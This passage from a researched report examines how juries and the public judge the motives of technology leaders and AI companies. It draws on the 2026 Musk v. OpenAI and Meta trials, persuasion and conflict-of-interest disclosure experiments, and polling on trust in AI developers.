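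None of these experiments tested a company that people know mainly through its founder, as many know xAI through Musk. Jago and Pfeffer's fifth experiment provides the nearest evidence. It asked 506 Americans to rate the same kinds of misconduct by five different actors, on a seven-point scale:

| Who did it | Average rating for unethicality |
|---|---|
| For-profit organisation | 5.27 |
| Nonprofit organisation | 4.88 |
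| Government agency | 4.60 |
| Family business | 4.54 |
| Individual person | 4.51 |

Participants judged a family business almost exactly as they judged a person, perhaps because they pictured the family. If people picture Musk when they hear about xAI, they may judge it somewhat less harshly than a corporation they don't associate with a particular person. But a family business also suggests a small firm with little power, which xAI is not. MacCoun's jurors were also stricter with a wealthy individual who was doing business, so people may still hold a founder to the standard they apply to businesses.

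People may judge a founder's company more harshly for breaking promises. If Haran is right, they will treat a founder's personal pledge as a moral promise, and breaking it as a betrayal. People can also use the founder's past to explain everything the company does, which may not be true of an ordinary chief executive's past.

Sevier uses Martin Shkreli as an example of how much anger one person can attract. In 2015 Shkreli, the chief executive of Turing Pharmaceuticals, raised the price of a life-saving drug from $13.50 to $750 a tablet, and news outlets called him the most hated man in America. A decade earlier, the drug company Merck had sold two cancer drugs to Ovation, which raised the price of a two-week supply from $77.50 to about $548. Sevier thinks the public was much less angry about this increase because Merck acted through another company. But Shkreli's increase was about 56-fold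 and Ovation's about sevenfold, and Shkreli was also easy to picture and dislike, so the comparison cannot show which difference mattered.

If voters or jurors blame a failure on a founder's greed, the company can replace the founder and keep the rules that let a chief executive release a model without anyone else's approval.

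## What did juries do when technology leaders' motives were on trial in 2026?

In the jury experiments, people mostly judged fictional strangers. In the spring of 2026, three American juries heard evidence about real technology companies with famous leaders. A jury in Oakland, California, heard Musk's case against OpenAI, and juries in Los Angeles and New Mexico heard claims that Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, had harmed young users. The Meta cases concern social media rather than AI, so they are useful here only as evidence about jurors.

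### What Musk had to prove

Musk's trial opened on 27 April. It covered three of the dozens of claims in a lawsuit he had filed in August 2024. According to Local News Matters' *The jury leaves us hanging*, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers moved those three ahead of the others because of their importance to the public. Musk claimed that:

- Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and OpenAI itself had breached a charitable trust, by using his gifts against the specific purpose for which he gave them;
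- the same defendants had unjustly enriched themselves by doing so;
- Microsoft, which invested $13 billion in OpenAI between 2019 and 2023, had helped them to breach the trust.

Much depended on whether Musk had given money to OpenAI for a specific purpose. Piedmont Exedra's *In the hands of humans* reported that the judge told jurors that a gift to a hospital for research on a particular disease creates a trust, but a gift to the hospital generally does not. Musk said he had given $38 million for the safe development of open-source AI that would enrich nobody. OpenAI replied that the money was general support.

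Jurors could not answer that question by judging Altman's character. An executive might break a trust while sincerely believing that a profit-making company would serve humanity best, and a greedy executive might keep to the trust's terms.

If the jury and the judge had sided with Musk, OpenAI and Microsoft might have had to pay OpenAI's nonprofit foundation up to $150 billion, according to Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). Musk also wanted Altman and Brockman to lose their posts, and he wanted the court to dismantle the for-profit company. The jury's role was only advisory, and Judge Gonzalez Rogers had kept the choice of remedies for herself.

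### Jurors who disliked both men

Before the trial, the jury consultant Laurie Kuslansky said in Bloomberg Government's *Musk v. Altman Case Will Test Jury Process for Rich and Famous* (2026) that neither Musk nor Altman was sympathetic. She still thought Musk might have the better story, because the claim that OpenAI was always supposed to be a nonprofit is simple and appealing, even if Musk himself is unappealing.

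Judge Gonzalez Rogers sent written questionnaires to potential jurors, and she and the lawyers then questioned 40 of them for five hours. Bloomberg Government's *Musk v. Altman Jurors ‘Rose Up to the Plate,’ Judge Seats Nine* (2026) describes the potential jurors' opinions of Musk and Altman as mostly negative or neutral. Several particularly resented Musk's work on the Trump administration's Department of Government Efficiency. One man questioned the motives of the whole AI industry. Gonzalez Rogers said of Musk, "The reality is that people don't like him," and added that many disliked Altman too.

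Only one prospective juror said he could not put aside his feelings about Musk, and the judge dismissed him. Lawyers for both sides asked her to remove others for bias, but she refused because she was convinced they would try to be fair. Each side then removed five people without having to give a reason.

A potential juror's promise to be fair is itself a claim of good intent, and someone who wanted to get on the jury to punish Musk would have made the same promise. Even sincere jurors may overestimate their self-control, since the mock jurors in Cicchini and White's experiment used a past conviction in a way the judge had forbidden. But the lawyers could search potential jurors' social media accounts, which made a false promise riskier.

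Jurors may also have arrived with information that nobody had tested in court. Shortly before the trial, news reports alleged that Altman had misled OpenAI's directors. The journalist Ronan Farrow had also written a long investigation of Altman for The New Yorker. On the day of jury selection, Farrow's post about it appeared in many users' feeds on X, which Musk owns, and Musk seemed to be promoting the post. Musk also posted that "Scam Altman" had stolen a charity.

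### A stolen charity or a jealous rival

The jury heard more than 20 witnesses over 11 days. Musk's lead lawyer, Steven Molo, presented the case as one of theft, repeatedly saying, "You can't steal a charity." According to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026), he compared OpenAI to a museum whose gift shop had taken it over and was selling the Picassos.

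Altman and Brockman testified that Musk had demanded control of OpenAI, stopped funding it when his co-founders refused, and tried to make it part of his car company, Tesla. In their account, he sued only after OpenAI had succeeded and he had started a competitor.

Both stories explain the same events by different motives. Musk may have left in 2018 because his partners had abandoned the mission he was funding, or because he could not bear to share power.

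Musk's lawyers presented hours of testimony about November 2023, when OpenAI's board fired Altman for not being "consistently candid" with it. He soon returned to his post. Molo argued that the episode called into question both Altman's integrity and his commitment to the mission. The directors had worked with Altman and owed a duty to the charity, so their judgment is better evidence of his honesty than a competitor's accusation. But a chief executive can mislead directors without misusing a donation. His quick return could mean that the board was wrong, or that it was right but lacked the power to make its decision last. The second possibility matters more to anyone deciding how much to rely on OpenAI's nonprofit control.

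Molo also questioned Brockman about a journal he kept in OpenAI's early days. In one entry, Brockman wrote that it would be "morally bankrupt" to start a for-profit company and cut Musk out. He also made notes on how he might get a billion dollars. By the time of the trial, his stake in OpenAI was worth about $30 billion.

A private journal is better evidence of motive than a public mission statement, because the writer usually isn't trying to persuade anyone. Even so, Brockman's "morally bankrupt" entry might show either that he knew the plan was wrong or that he had a conscience and was arguing with himself. His interest in money is clearer, but he could have wanted a fortune and also believed in the mission.

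OpenAI's lawyers attacked Musk's motives in return. Musk had testified that AGI must be developed safely, but he had once called a young safety researcher at OpenAI a "jackass" for warning that a race to build it could be dangerous. He said profit should not drive the people who build AGI, but he now develops it inside SpaceX, a for-profit company he controls. In 2025 he led a group of investors who offered $97 billion for the nonprofit's assets.

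These facts are evidence that Musk was hypocritical, but he could still be the victim of a breach of trust. They are more relevant to OpenAI's claim that he sued to damage a competitor.

After two weeks of testimony, Bloomberg Law's *Musk v. Altman Comes Down to Credibility* (2026) reported that nobody had produced a decisive document. Gonzalez Rogers said the trial, like many others, "boils down to who the jurors are going to believe".

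### A verdict about the date

The jurors began deliberating at 8:30 a.m. on 18 May and by 10:23 had unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. They answered only two of the eight questions on the verdict form, according to MLex's *Jury in Musk, OpenAI trial files verdict form with US court* (2026).

Musk had three years to sue OpenAI for breach of trust and two for unjust enrichment, so the cut-off dates were 5 August 2021 and 5 August 2022. If he knew, or should have known, about a claim before its cut-off date, he had lost the right to bring it.

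OpenAI pointed out that it had set up its for-profit arm in 2019 and that Musk's direct donations had stopped in 2017. Microsoft's lawyer repeatedly cited a September 2020 post in which Musk wrote that Microsoft had "captured" OpenAI. Musk replied that he had not objected to Microsoft's 2019 and 2021 deals. He said the wrong became clear only in 2023, when a $10 billion investment removed the limits on investors' profits.

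OpenAI denied wronging Musk, but it also had to argue that he should have noticed the alleged wrong much earlier. These arguments are compatible because the jury only had to decide when Musk had enough information to bring his claim.

Savitt, OpenAI's lead lawyer, denied that the decision was technical. He told reporters that the jurors had found Musk's claims to be "stories, not facts", and that Musk had held back his claims to use them as a weapon against a competitor. Molo called the verdict technical and stressed that there was no finding on whether OpenAI had breached a trust. Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI* (2026) quotes Musk calling the verdict a "calendar technicality".

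Savitt claimed too much, because the jurors did not have to decide why Musk waited or whether OpenAI had kept to its mission. But the timing was a real question of fact. Gonzalez Rogers had twice refused to end the case on that ground because the two sides disputed the facts, and after the verdict she said that substantial evidence supported the jury's finding.

The jury's finding doesn't show that jurors thought Musk had lied about the date, because his claims would also have been too late if he merely should have known earlier. Jurors who thought Altman had betrayed the charity could have reached the same verdict as jurors who thought Musk was a jealous rival. The speed of the decision doesn't reveal their views either, since a jury can answer a question about a date quickly whatever it thinks of the people involved. Press reports of the verdict quoted lawyers, the judge and outside experts,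 but no jurors.

Gonzalez Rogers accepted the verdict at once. Molo said he would ask for permission to appeal without waiting for the rest of Musk's lawsuit. In Bloomberg Law's *Rare Advisory Jury May Complicate Musk Appeal* (2026), the jury researcher Shari Diamond said an advisory verdict technically has "no standing" with a higher court, which suggests Musk would have to challenge the judge's decision itself. The law professor Shubha Ghosh thought an appeal on such grounds would rarely be possible, because the rule on time limits is usually clear.

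### Almost two weeks of deliberation in Los Angeles

The Los Angeles jury said much more about a company's state of mind. A 20-year-old woman, whom the court called K.G.M. and her lawyers called Kaley, said she had become addicted to Meta's Instagram and Google's YouTube as a child because of their attention-grabbing design. She had also sued TikTok and Snap, but they settled, so only Meta and Google went to trial.

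Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, testified that Instagram does not allow children under 13 but that the rule is hard to enforce because "a meaningful number of people" lie about their age, CBS News reported. During the trial, the Tech Oversight Project, a campaign group, publicised internal Meta documents. According to Common Dreams, they included a 2015 review that found four million children on Instagram and a message in which an employee wrote "We're basically pushers."

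The group chose the most damaging lines, and one employee's message does not establish what Meta's leaders intended. The review is stronger evidence. It is consistent with the rule against young children but suggests that Meta knew how often children broke it. Both a well-meaning company and a cynical one could easily adopt an unenforced rule or a slogan.

The jurors deliberated for more than 40 hours over almost two weeks. At one point they told the judge, Carolyn Kuhl, that they were struggling to agree about one of the two defendants. According to Fox Business' *Jury finds Meta, Google liable in landmark social media addiction trial*, she sent them back with their original instructions and suggested they read the details aloud.

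On 25 March the jurors found that Meta and Google had designed their platforms negligently and failed to warn users of the dangers. They awarded Kaley $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages. Meta's share of the $6 million was $4.2 million and Google's was $1.8 million.

According to AFP, two jurors, Matthew and Victoria, explained the decision to reporters. Matthew said the deliberations took so long because the jury went through every witness's evidence "in both directions" and asked where it led. Victoria said the jury had concentrated on what happened to Kaley and on what the platforms had in place to prevent harm.

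She thought Zuckerberg's testimony hurt Meta because "he changed it back and forth". She also said he should have known what he was going to tell the jurors before he said it. Her first complaint is reasonable, since changing an answer can be a sign of dishonesty. The second is about preparation, and a well-coached dishonest witness would have avoided it.

Victoria also said the jury set the compensation by multiplying an average salary by 40 working years, reduced from 60, and considering what work Kaley could realistically do. The award comes to $75,000 for each of the 40 years. Hans and Ermann's students had no such calculation to guide them on pain and suffering, and there they treated the corporation much more harshly than Mr. Jones.

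The punitive damages were meant to send the companies a message. "We wanted them to feel it," Victoria said. Meta's total share of the damages equaled about eleven minutes of its 2025 revenue, so this one case probably had little financial effect on the company, although thousands of similar lawsuits were pending.

Kuhl refused a new trial on 9 June. Meta and Google had claimed protection under Section 230, a federal law that generally shields online platforms from liability for what their users post. According to Insurance Journal's *Google and Meta Denied New Trial in Youth Social Media Addiction Case* (2026), she replied that the law does not cover design choices and that the jury had repeatedly heard instructions to ignore content.

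She also found substantial evidence that Meta had wilfully and consciously disregarded its young users' safety, according to *Court Denies Meta and Google’s Bid to Overturn Historic K.G.M. Verdict* (2026), a press release from Kaley's lawyers at the Social Media Victims Law Center. A judge at that stage asks only whether the evidence could support the jury's finding, so her ruling does not mean that she would have reached the same verdict. Both companies appealed in July, according to *YouTube, Meta challenge jury on social media addiction verdict* (So, 2026).

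### New Mexico and a settlement in Oakland

The day before the Los Angeles verdict, a New Mexico jury found that Meta had misled users about the safety of its platforms and ordered it to pay $375 million. Meta's lawyers had argued that the company discloses the risks and works to remove harmful material. A spokesperson said afterwards that Meta was confident in its record of protecting teenagers.

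The jurors could not order Meta to change its platforms. According to Newsday, a judge would decide in a second phase whether the platforms were a public nuisance and whether Meta should pay for programmes to repair the harm.

In August, Gonzalez Rogers presided over another trial in Oakland, in a case that 29 states had brought against Meta. The trial ended in its second week, before Zuckerberg could testify, when Meta agreed to pay $17 billion to settle the claims of 47 states. That is about 8 per cent of its 2025 revenue, based on figures in *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (Ortutay, 2026). Virginia's attorney general said Meta had intentionally deceived the public, but no jury decided whether it had.

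The settlement also requires changes at Meta, including a hard limit on the time children can spend on Instagram and Facebook each day. Meta must hire an independent auditor with broad access to information and the right to talk to the attorneys general. OPB's *California says states, Meta agree to $17 billion settlement* (2026) reported that a court order would forbid the company from making misleading statements about its safety features.

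These terms make Meta's intentions less important, which the Los Angeles award could not do. But both may have come from the same pressure, since two juries had already ruled against Meta and more trials were coming.

### How the question limited the role of motive

The Oakland and Los Angeles juries both heard weeks of evidence about technology leaders' motives. The Oakland jurors could reach their verdict without weighing that evidence, because they first had to decide whether Musk had sued in time. If they had found that he had, they would next have considered the terms of a gift and how the money was used.

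In Los Angeles, jurors could find Meta and Google negligent without deciding that anyone had a bad motive. To award punitive damages, they also had to find malice, oppression or fraud, so half of the $6 million depended on the companies' state of mind. Such a finding need not mean that Meta wanted to hurt children, because consciously ignoring a known danger was enough.

The New Mexico jury considered what Meta had told its users. That is easier to check than a motive, because jurors can compare a company's public statements with its internal records.

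The Oakland result fits the story model, since a simple and appealing story failed when it lacked something the law required. But it also fits a jury that disliked both men and welcomed a quick way to finish. Without the jurors' accounts, nobody can tell which happened.

Musk's two claims against OpenAI could have gone differently with other decision-makers. Before the verdict, Piedmont Exedra's reporters gave three chatbots the jury instructions, the verdict form and 33 of their own articles. Perplexity's chatbot found that Musk had sued too late, while Claude and ChatGPT found that he had sued in time and that OpenAI had breached a trust. Chatbots that read about the trial are a poor substitute for jurors who saw the witnesses, but their disagreement supports the judge's view that there was a real dispute about timing.

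### Documents, witnesses and memory

Internal documents were important in both trials. OpenAI's emails, text messages and journal entries recorded its founders' hopes and fears as they argued over its future. Meta's documents described its product and the children who used it, so they were relevant to negligence regardless of what its leaders felt.

Hastie and Pennington thought jurors give credibility too little weight, but Victoria's remarks about Zuckerberg suggest it mattered a good deal to at least one juror. It may matter more when the witness heads the company and jurors can watch him answer, unlike study participants who only read a transcript.

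Her comments also bear on the open question of how people judge a company they know through its founder. She called Zuckerberg "the guru" and counted his confusion against Meta. An ordinary executive who gave the same answers might have done the company less harm.

Victoria and Matthew spoke after they had decided against Meta, so their explanations may lean towards the verdict they chose, as the memories in Pennington and Hastie's experiment did. They may sincerely remember Zuckerberg's changes of answer as more important than they were. They were also only two members of the jury, and Victoria said some jurors disagreed with most of its decision.

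Lupfer and his colleagues found that attacks influence mock jurors more than praise does, and the lawyers in Oakland behaved as if the same were true of real jurors. Piedmont Exedra noted how intensely each side attacked the other's leaders and suggested that jurors might believe neither. The verdict cannot show whether the attacks worked.

### What jurors already thought of the leader

Ellen Leggett, another jury consultant, predicted before the Oakland trial that jurors would notice personalities first and then focus on the facts. The careful review of witnesses that Matthew described fits her prediction, though it happened in a different trial.

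Musk's other jury trial of 2026 shows how hard it is to measure the effect of jurors' dislike. In March, a San Francisco jury found that he had misled Twitter's investors before he bought the company. During jury selection, Judge Charles Breyer had said it would be impossible to find jurors who had no feelings about Musk. According to Bloomberg Law's *Musk Rips Twitter Verdict, Says $4.20 Jury ‘Joke’ Mocks Him* (2026), Musk's lawyer complained that the jurors had mocked Musk by writing one figure on the verdict form, $4.20, in blue ink. The number 420 is slang for smoking cannabis.

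The ink may have been a joke at Musk's expense, but jurors can make fun of a man after the evidence has convinced them he was in the wrong. In November, Musk asked an appeals court to reverse the verdict, arguing that the shareholders had not proved that his announcement caused Twitter's share price to fall, according to The News International's *Elon Musk takes Twitter fraud verdict fight to US appeals court* (2026).

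Four verdicts are too few to show how much the evidence, the legal questions or the reputations mattered, because all three changed from case to case. Musk lost in front of two juries in the San Francisco Bay Area within two months. Local jurors may have punished him for his politics, but he was the defendant in one case and the plaintiff in the other, and the Oakland jury had a separate reason to reject his claims. Altman won in Oakland although many potential jurors disliked him too. Meta lost in Los Angeles and New Mexico, where the evidence was about children.

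## Which messengers and messages persuade people of good motives?

Zuckerberg, Musk and Altman had to answer hostile lawyers in front of a jury. Voters and legislators mostly hear such people in interviews, speeches and advertisements, where nobody cross-examines them. These audiences must decide for themselves how much to discount the claims of a speaker who gains from being believed. Since the 1940s, researchers have studied how well people do this.

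### What audiences know about persuasion

Friestad and Wright (1994) wrote in *The Persuasion Knowledge Model* that theories of persuasion had long ignored what ordinary people know about it. They proposed that people learn what persuaders want and which tactics they use, and draw on this knowledge when somebody tries to persuade them. Isaac and Calder (2025) describe persuasion knowledge in *Thirty years of persuasion knowledge research* as an understanding of common marketing tactics combined with assumptions about what marketers hope to gain from them.

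If this is right, the same message can impress one audience and put off another. Someone who has never heard a company warn about its own product may admire its honesty, but someone who regards such warnings as a sales technique will not.

*Controversy matters*, a 2017 study, asked people about a scientist who took a public position on flu, marijuana, severe weather or climate change. People who thought the scientist wanted to serve the public found the scientist more credible, and those who suspected self-promotion found the scientist less credible. For flu, marijuana and severe weather, credibility was roughly three to five times as strongly linked to perceived public service as to perceived self-promotion. These are correlations, so people may have credited good motives to scientists whose conclusions they already liked.

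### Speaking against one's own interest

In a 1978 experiment, Eagly, Wood and Chaiken tested how listeners take a speaker's interests into account. The scenario was a small town in the American West whose main employer was polluting a river. Overhauling the company's waste disposal might bankrupt it, while changing gradually might ruin the river permanently. Initially neutral participants received part of a campaign speech in which a lawyer running for mayor argued for the overhaul.

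The speech always took the same side, but some participants learned that the lawyer had worked with environmental interests and others that he had worked with industrial ones. The researchers also varied whether he was addressing the company's workers or a crowd of environmentalists and businesspeople who depended on tourism.

In *Generality of the causal inference mediation of opinion change* (Wood, 1978), participants discounted the speech for two reasons. When the lawyer had an environmental past, they thought he was sincere but suspected that his background had distorted his view of the facts ("knowledge bias"). When he told environmentalists what they wanted to hear, they thought he was insincere ("reporting bias"). In both cases he persuaded people less than a lawyer who took a position that went against his background or his audience's views.

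If neither the lawyer's past nor his audience explains why he wants the overhaul, the most likely remaining explanation is that the evidence convinced him. The likelihood ratio supports this inference, because a former ally of industry would seldom demand an expensive clean-up if the river were fine.

Wood lists nine earlier studies in which speakers who defied expectations generally seemed more honest and impartial, and persuaded more people, than speakers who confirmed them. In one, by Walster, Aronson and Abrahams (1966), a criminal argued for stronger law enforcement, and Rozenberg Quarterly's *Being Human Chapter 8 Persuasion* describes him as very persuasive. But Koeske and Crano found in 1968 that a speaker who said what people expected lost a little credibility but was just as persuasive as a speaker about whom they had no expectations. Listeners may therefore notice self-interest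 and still make little allowance for it.

### When speakers disclose their interests

Listeners can only adjust for a conflict of interest they know about, so rules in finance and medicine often require advisers to disclose theirs. Cain's *The Dirt on Coming Clean* describes an experiment with Loewenstein and Moore, first published in 2005, that tested whether disclosure helps. The researchers assigned 147 students to be estimators or advisers. Estimators saw a jar of coins for about ten seconds from three feet away and guessed its value, earning more for accuracy. Advisers examined the jar closely and suggested a value to the estimators. One group of advisers earned more when the estimator was accurate, and two groups earned more when the estimator guessed too high. Estimators were told about the conflict of interest in only one of those two groups.

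The jars held $18.16 on average. These were the results:

| | Adviser paid for accuracy | Conflict hidden | Conflict disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average advice | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Average estimate | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Average size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's average earnings per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

Disclosure raised the advice by $4, but estimators discounted it by only about $2.50 more, which was not enough to offset the extra exaggeration. Cain suggests that some advisers exaggerated because they expected listeners to discount their advice, and that others felt less guilty about misleading someone who had been warned.

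The coin jars were a flawed test. Advisers tended to undervalue them even when they had no reason to mislead, so inflated advice was sometimes closer to the truth. Estimators who knew about the conflict of interest were right on average, but their individual guesses were much more scattered. Chance could also explain the increase in how much estimators discounted the advice.

The researchers therefore ran a second experiment, in which 261 people estimated the sale prices of four houses in Pittsburgh. The houses had sold for about $190,000 on average. Advisers without a conflict suggested about $204,000, those with a hidden conflict $236,000, and those who had to disclose their conflict $255,000. This time estimators discounted the advice significantly after disclosure, but they still earned less than estimators who didn't know about the conflict (Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, 2011, *The Limits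 of Transparency*).

Later work supports the finding about advisers better than the finding about listeners. A direct replication of the house experiment again found that disclosure made advice more biased, but found little or no change in listeners' estimates, accuracy or discounting. When the replication's author pooled its results with the original ones, listeners were still financially worse off with disclosure. Another experiment, on financial advice, found that disclosure neither made advisers exaggerate more nor harmed clients.

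People can also follow advice they distrust. *The paradox of disclosure* (Sah, 2023) describes an experiment on a ferry between Long Island and Connecticut, in which a man offered more than 250 passengers $5 for completing a survey. They could swap the money for a lottery ticket worth less on average. When he gave no advice, 8 per cent did so, compared with 20 per cent when he recommended the lottery. When he added that he would get a bonus if they chose it, 42 per cent did, although they trusted him less. Passengers reported not wanting to imply that he was biased and feeling pressure not to cost him his bonus.

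This pressure depends on who discloses the conflict of interest. In another experiment that Sah reports, 84 per cent of people took an adviser's bad recommendation when the adviser told them of the conflict, but only 52 per cent did when a third party told them. Trust was similar in both groups. Letting people change their minds after the adviser had left reduced compliance from 88 to 50 per cent. A voter reading a developer's blog post can reject it without embarrassment, but a legislator in a private meeting with a chief executive faces much the same pressure as a ferry passenger. The legislator would do better to learn about the company's interests from staff and decide after the executive has gone.

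Disclosing a bias can even make a speaker more convincing. Sah and her colleagues showed about 450 men a video in which an actor playing a surgeon discussed surgery and radiation for prostate cancer. When he said that being a surgeon biased him towards surgery, 74 per cent chose surgery, compared with 65 per cent when he did not. The men took the remark as a sign of expertise. An AI executive who says "I'm biased, I build these systems" could get the same benefit.

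Some people may also take an adviser's disclosure of a conflict of interest as a sign of honesty. In *Disclosures About Disclosures*, Taha and Petrocelli (2015) found that people discounted the advice more when the adviser also had to say that the law required the disclosure. Sah, however, found the same drop in trust and the same pressure to comply whether advisers presented their disclosure as voluntary or compulsory.

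Advisers who give good advice can still lose trust when they have to disclose a conflict of interest. In *Conflict of Interest Disclosure With High-Quality Advice*, Sah and Feiler (2020) found this effect, which they call a disclosure penalty, in six experiments with 1,766 participants. An AI developer who gives a legislator accurate advice could lose trust in the same way.

Disclosure may do more to change speakers' behavior than to help listeners judge it. *Keeping a Clean Reputation* cites research from US medicine, where doctors often receive payments from drug companies. After Massachusetts passed a disclosure law, prescriptions for several types of drug fell. A 2012 federal disclosure law had little effect on average payments and led companies to pay larger sums to fewer doctors.

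### Acts that back up words

An audience can also judge speakers by whether they do what they recommend. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich calls this a credibility-enhancing display. *Explaining costly religious practices* gives his example of someone who says that blue mushrooms are safe to eat and then eats one. His theory resembles signalling theory but depends less on the act being a message. People copy the beliefs and habits of those around them who seem successful, and are more likely to adopt a belief from someone who evidently lives by it.

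In 2018, Kraft-Todd and colleagues studied a programme that promoted home solar panels in 58 American towns. Community organisers who had installed panels through the programme recruited 62.8 per cent more residents than organisers who had not. An earlier version of the analysis, covering 56 towns, found a difference of 38 per cent, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size. Organisers who installed panels may also have been keener or better at recruiting. Three randomised survey experiments with 1,805 people in total addressed that problem and found the same effect. The effect came from what people thought the organiser believed about solar panels.

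An organiser who buys solar panels shows that they think the panels are worth having, but the purchase is much weaker evidence that they care about their neighbours. Similarly, a founder who invests a fortune in an AI company gives good evidence that they believe in AI, but almost none that they want to share its benefits.

A company can damage its image by advertising its good works. Yoon, Gürhan-Canli and Schwarz (2006), in *The Effect of Corporate Social Responsibility (CSR) Activities on Companies*, ran three experiments on companies with bad reputations. Charitable activity improved a company's image when people thought its motives were sincere, did nothing when its motives were unclear, and damaged its image when they seemed insincere. The damage was greatest when the cause plainly served the company's interests and people learned of the charity from the company itself. Perceived sincerity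 also depended on how much the company gave compared with how much it spent advertising its giving.

AI safety research plainly serves an AI developer's interests, since safer models are easier to sell. The experiments therefore suggest that a distrusted developer would gain little from advertising its safety grants, and might do better if a university reported receiving one. But Yoon and colleagues studied companies with bad reputations, and a developer that people already trust may get more credit for the same grant.

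### Stories and statistics

Speakers also choose between telling stories and giving statistics. In a 2015 meta-analysis, which pooled the results of many experiments, Zebregs and colleagues found that statistics had more effect on beliefs and attitudes, while stories had more effect on intentions. In another meta-analysis in 2020, Freling and colleagues found that statistics persuaded more when people were not emotionally involved, and that stories persuaded more when the subject was a severe threat, a health problem or something that affected people personally.

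Someone who thinks of frontier AI as office software may respond to the failure rate in a safety test, while someone who fears for their job or their children may remember one vivid case.

These comparisons do not directly test character narratives against structural evidence. A nonprofit's power to dismiss a company's directors is structural evidence but not a statistic, and a good speaker could easily turn it into a story about a board that once used the power. To compare character narratives with structural evidence, researchers would have to give some people a founder's account of why she started the company and others an equally long and vivid account of who can overrule her. They would then ask both groups whether they liked the company and how much it should be allowed to do without supervision.

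### One audience at Harvard

On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute spoke at Harvard for about 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he co-wrote. The Harvard physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising counterarguments, before the audience asked questions. Kestin and Soares asked attendees before and after the event how likely AI was to cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment if companies developed it largely unimpeded (*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, 2026).

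About 180 people attended and 89 answered both surveys. Their average estimate rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. The median rose by one band, from 50 to 70 per cent, which exaggerates the change because the bands were broad. Twenty-nine people raised their answer, 6 lowered it and 54 did not change it.

People who had known little about the subject changed their estimates the most. Nine of these 15 people raised their estimate and none lowered it, while none of the ten self-described experts raised theirs and two lowered it. The newcomers' confidence in their answers also rose the most. People who know least may therefore be the easiest to persuade and may quickly become more confident in their new view, but 15 people are too few to establish this.

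Kestin and Soares had no control group, so they could not separate the effect of the talk from the effects of answering the same question twice or wanting to agree with the speaker. The audience had chosen to attend an event with an alarming title, and their median estimate beforehand was 50 per cent, compared with 5 per cent among AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023. The two researchers were the event's speaker and moderator, which gave them an interest in the result. They did not ask whether anyone trusted Soares more afterwards, so their figures show how people responded to an argument, not how they judged the motives behind it.

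### When a developer warns about its own product

Soares was promoting a book, but he does not sell AI models, so his warning is hard to treat as an advertisement for one. Warnings from frontier developers are more ambiguous. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

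One interpretation is that the executives were being candid. People expect a company to praise its products and play down their dangers, so an executive who warns of extinction seems to be in the same position as the industry lawyer who demanded a clean-up. The warning could frighten customers, invite regulation and provide evidence for future lawsuits, so on this view the best explanation is that the executives believe it.

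The other interpretation is that the warning is marketing. A technology that could end humanity must be extraordinarily powerful, which attracts investors and customers. Warning about the whole industry also lets one company present itself as the careful one, and regulation might burden smaller rivals more than the company that asked for it. On this view, the warning is what people should expect from a clever company, so they have no reason to give the company extra credit.

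A warning's cost to the company helps to decide between the two. A general statement about extinction probably loses a developer few sales, and several competitors signed the same one, so people cannot tell from it which of them is sincere. A statement that a particular model failed a particular test, and that customers should not use it for medical advice, costs more because rivals can quote it. Delaying the model's release would cost more still.

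The listener's own opinion matters too. Wood suspected that people who strongly disagree with a position will not believe the facts led the speaker to it, even when it goes against the speaker's interests. Someone who finds a warning about extinction absurd will therefore look for another motive, such as marketing. Someone who already worries about AI may see the same warning as a brave admission.

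People often confuse two criticisms of executives who warn about AI, one alleging reporting bias and the other knowledge bias. Critics who call the warnings marketing accuse executives of reporting bias, or not saying what they think. Other sceptics may accept that the executives are sincere but think they have spent too long among people who share their fears, which is a knowledge bias. A lay person who decides that an executive is sincere has answered only the first criticism.

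Developers also face a problem with credibility-enhancing displays, because they build the thing they warn about. To many people, this is like eating blue mushrooms while saying they are poisonous. Anthropic answers that it is making a "calculated bet" on having careful companies at the frontier. This argument is coherent, but it is harder for people to judge than an act would be, and an insincere company could make it too.

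Comparing the warning with one from a person who has less to gain might help. The statement's signers also included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. But Loewenstein and colleagues found that a second opinion helped people discount biased advice only when they knew which adviser was biased, the biased advice was clearly biased, and both pieces of advice arrived together. With AI, the two warnings may be identical, and the earlier evidence on experts' ties to companies makes it hard to be sure that anyone is unbiased.

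None of the persuasion experiments above used an AI developer as the speaker. Researchers could test the two interpretations by randomly varying whether the same warning comes from a developer or a university scientist, and whether the developer then delays its product or sells it on schedule. If warnings work as marketing, people who hear one from a developer that keeps selling should think the product is more powerful and be more eager to buy it. If listeners treat warnings as candour, trust in the developer should rise, most of all after a delay. Both effects could appear, because a sincere warning can also increase sales.

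## What do people believe about AI companies, and on what grounds?

Most Americans do not trust AI companies as a group, according to several polls from late 2025 and 2026. Far fewer have any opinion about a particular company, and those who do often judge it by its leader or by one event in the news.

### How much people trust the industry

The largest survey came from an AI company, Anthropic (2026), which had the polling firm YouGov question 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over online between 1 November and 11 December 2025 for a series called the Public Record. Only 15 per cent said they trusted AI companies to make decisions about how to develop and use AI. More trusted state and local government (19 per cent), the federal government and international bodies (20 per cent each), and independent experts (43 per cent). The same announcement promotes Anthropic's proposals for compulsory outside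 testing, and public distrust of AI companies strengthens the case for them, so publishing such an unflattering figure may be less against the company's interest than it seems.

*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults, conducted from 17 to 23 February. *The AI Trust Report* (Laughlin, 2026) uses a Morning Consult poll of 1,048 adults taken on 6 May and the firm's continuous tracking of named brands. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) covers businesses of every kind, not just AI developers.

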